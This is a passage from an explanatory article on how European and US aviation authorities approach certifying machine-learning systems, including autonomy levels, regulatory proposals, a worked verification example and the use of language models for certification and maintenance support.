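| 2 | May choose and carry out actions | Oversees everything and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Safeguards the operation, possibly from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts | None |

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A system that only suggests a turn is at Level 1, but if the pilot is likely to follow a wrong suggestion into a mountain, its failure could still be catastrophic.

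EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications, and EASA will initially reject any learned component that includes software or hardware at design assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no known answers, it will accept only level D. A developer also cannot claim a lower level for the network by arguing that it is a small part of a larger system. For some air traffic systems, the draft standard ED-324 covers assurance levels that EASA does not yet accept, so a company could follow the standard in full and still not get approval.

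### EASA's rules in 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into regulation. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for how aviation would meet the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that a certified system must not keep learning in operation. Developers have to retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

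The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, so manufacturers cannot yet certify an aircraft against the first. EASA can still approve individual projects under special conditions, and in 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first such approvals by the end of that year.

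In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

### The FAA works case by case

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started later than EASA, and its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles instead of detailed rules. The FAA recommends that developers use existing safety processes wherever those are adequate, start with applications that can do little harm, and gain experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft and drones. Like EASA, it will begin with "learned" systems, which no longer change, and leave "learning" systems for later. It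 also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for that one project and record it in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The network is at level D because it only gives advice and the pilot decides. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, how it was trained and how the data was collected, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can meet its requirements.

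This case was favourable because the stakes were low and a conventional algorithm already does the job. Engineers can use that algorithm to calculate a reference answer for any input, then check the network's answer against it. Nobody has such an algorithm for finding a runway in a photograph, let alone for answering a question in English.

The FAA also thinks ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. A team could document every training step properly and still produce a network that fails in fog. The FAA wants requirements for measurable characteristics of the network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to accept one standard, since duplicate certification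 could make machine learning too expensive to use. Their employers would pay for the duplication, but the concern is reasonable because the industry sells the same aircraft on both continents.

### Where formal methods fit

Several of these requirements are close to properties that neural network verifiers can prove. EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated the connection in ForMuLA, a joint study published in 2023. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life (RUL) of an engine component. Collins has also supplied the verification competition with a test problem of this kind, which Kaulen and colleagues list as "collins-rul-cnn".

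A toy network shows what a proof could contribute. Suppose it estimates the remaining life L, in hours, from a vibration reading v between 0 and 10:

```
L = 500 - 40*ReLU(v - 2) + 10*ReLU(v - 5)
```

An engineer might require that stronger vibration never increases the estimate. The estimate stays at 500 hours up to v = 2, falls by 40 hours per unit of vibration between 2 and 5, and falls by 30 hours per unit above 5, so the requirement holds for every reading. The same three cases prove that a sensor error of 0.1 changes the estimate by at most 4 hours, which is the kind of sensitivity limit the FAA has in mind.

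Suppose that training had produced 50 instead of 10 in the last term. Above v = 5, the estimate would rise by 10 hours for each unit of v, so a component that shook harder would seem to last longer. If the test data contained few readings above 5, the average error could still be low, but a verifier would find the fault.

But no proof about this formula can show that a component with a reading of 5 really has 380 hours left. Showing that requires measurements of real components that operated in the same conditions as the ones in service. Formal methods can support the evidence on robustness and unintended behaviour, but not the evidence that the data represent the world. EASA is still exploring formal methods as one acceptable method among several, and doesn't require them.

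### Language models in the aircraft and in the office

The current proposals do not yet cover generative AI. EASA's 2024 concept paper includes large language models in the agency's long-term plans but not in the guidance. The announcement of NPA 2025-07, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, also mentions generative AI only as a future extension. EASA is studying the subject, and its September 2026 conference included a session on research into large language models.

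Extending the rules will be difficult because they require evidence suited to a narrow task. Developers must define the system's operating conditions and show that the data represent them. Engineers can list the inputs and their ranges for a cruising altitude, but a chatbot's input is anything a person might type. Developers must also check the quality of the training data, which is feasible for a set of labelled runway photographs but hardly for all the text a large language model learns from.

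These obstacles matter much less for a model that helps engineers with paperwork on the ground. Stoppa (2025), in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*, proposes using language models to help engineers work through certification documents for new kinds of engine. Xcert AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's conference, also helps engineers with certification. If such a tool misreads a regulation, an engineer can correct the error before it affects an aircraft.

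Under EASA's 2026 paper, whether a tool needs qualification depends on how people use its output. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on the output for a safety-related task without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. DO-178C already applies this principle to code generators.

The same language model can fall on either side of that line. Suppose an engineer asks it for a table showing which test covers each of 50 requirements, then checks all 50 rows against the test records. A mistake by the model only wastes time. If the engineer instead asks whether any of 2,000 incident reports mentions smoke in the cabin, and the model answers "no", the engineer can fully check that answer only by reading all 2,000 reports, and is otherwise relying on the model.

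The Lufthansa Group, in partnership with EASA, has investigated a maintenance troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. If the assistant only points a mechanic to a page in the approved manual, the mechanic can check the page before touching the aircraft. But if it identifies a part as faulty and the mechanic replaces that part without further tests, a wrong answer could leave the real fault in place.

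The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in Halldale's article that AI systems may present made-up solutions without alerting the user. EASA's 2026 paper also states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. A pilot who has ten seconds to act on a suggestion has the authority to reject it but may not have time to find out that it is wrong.
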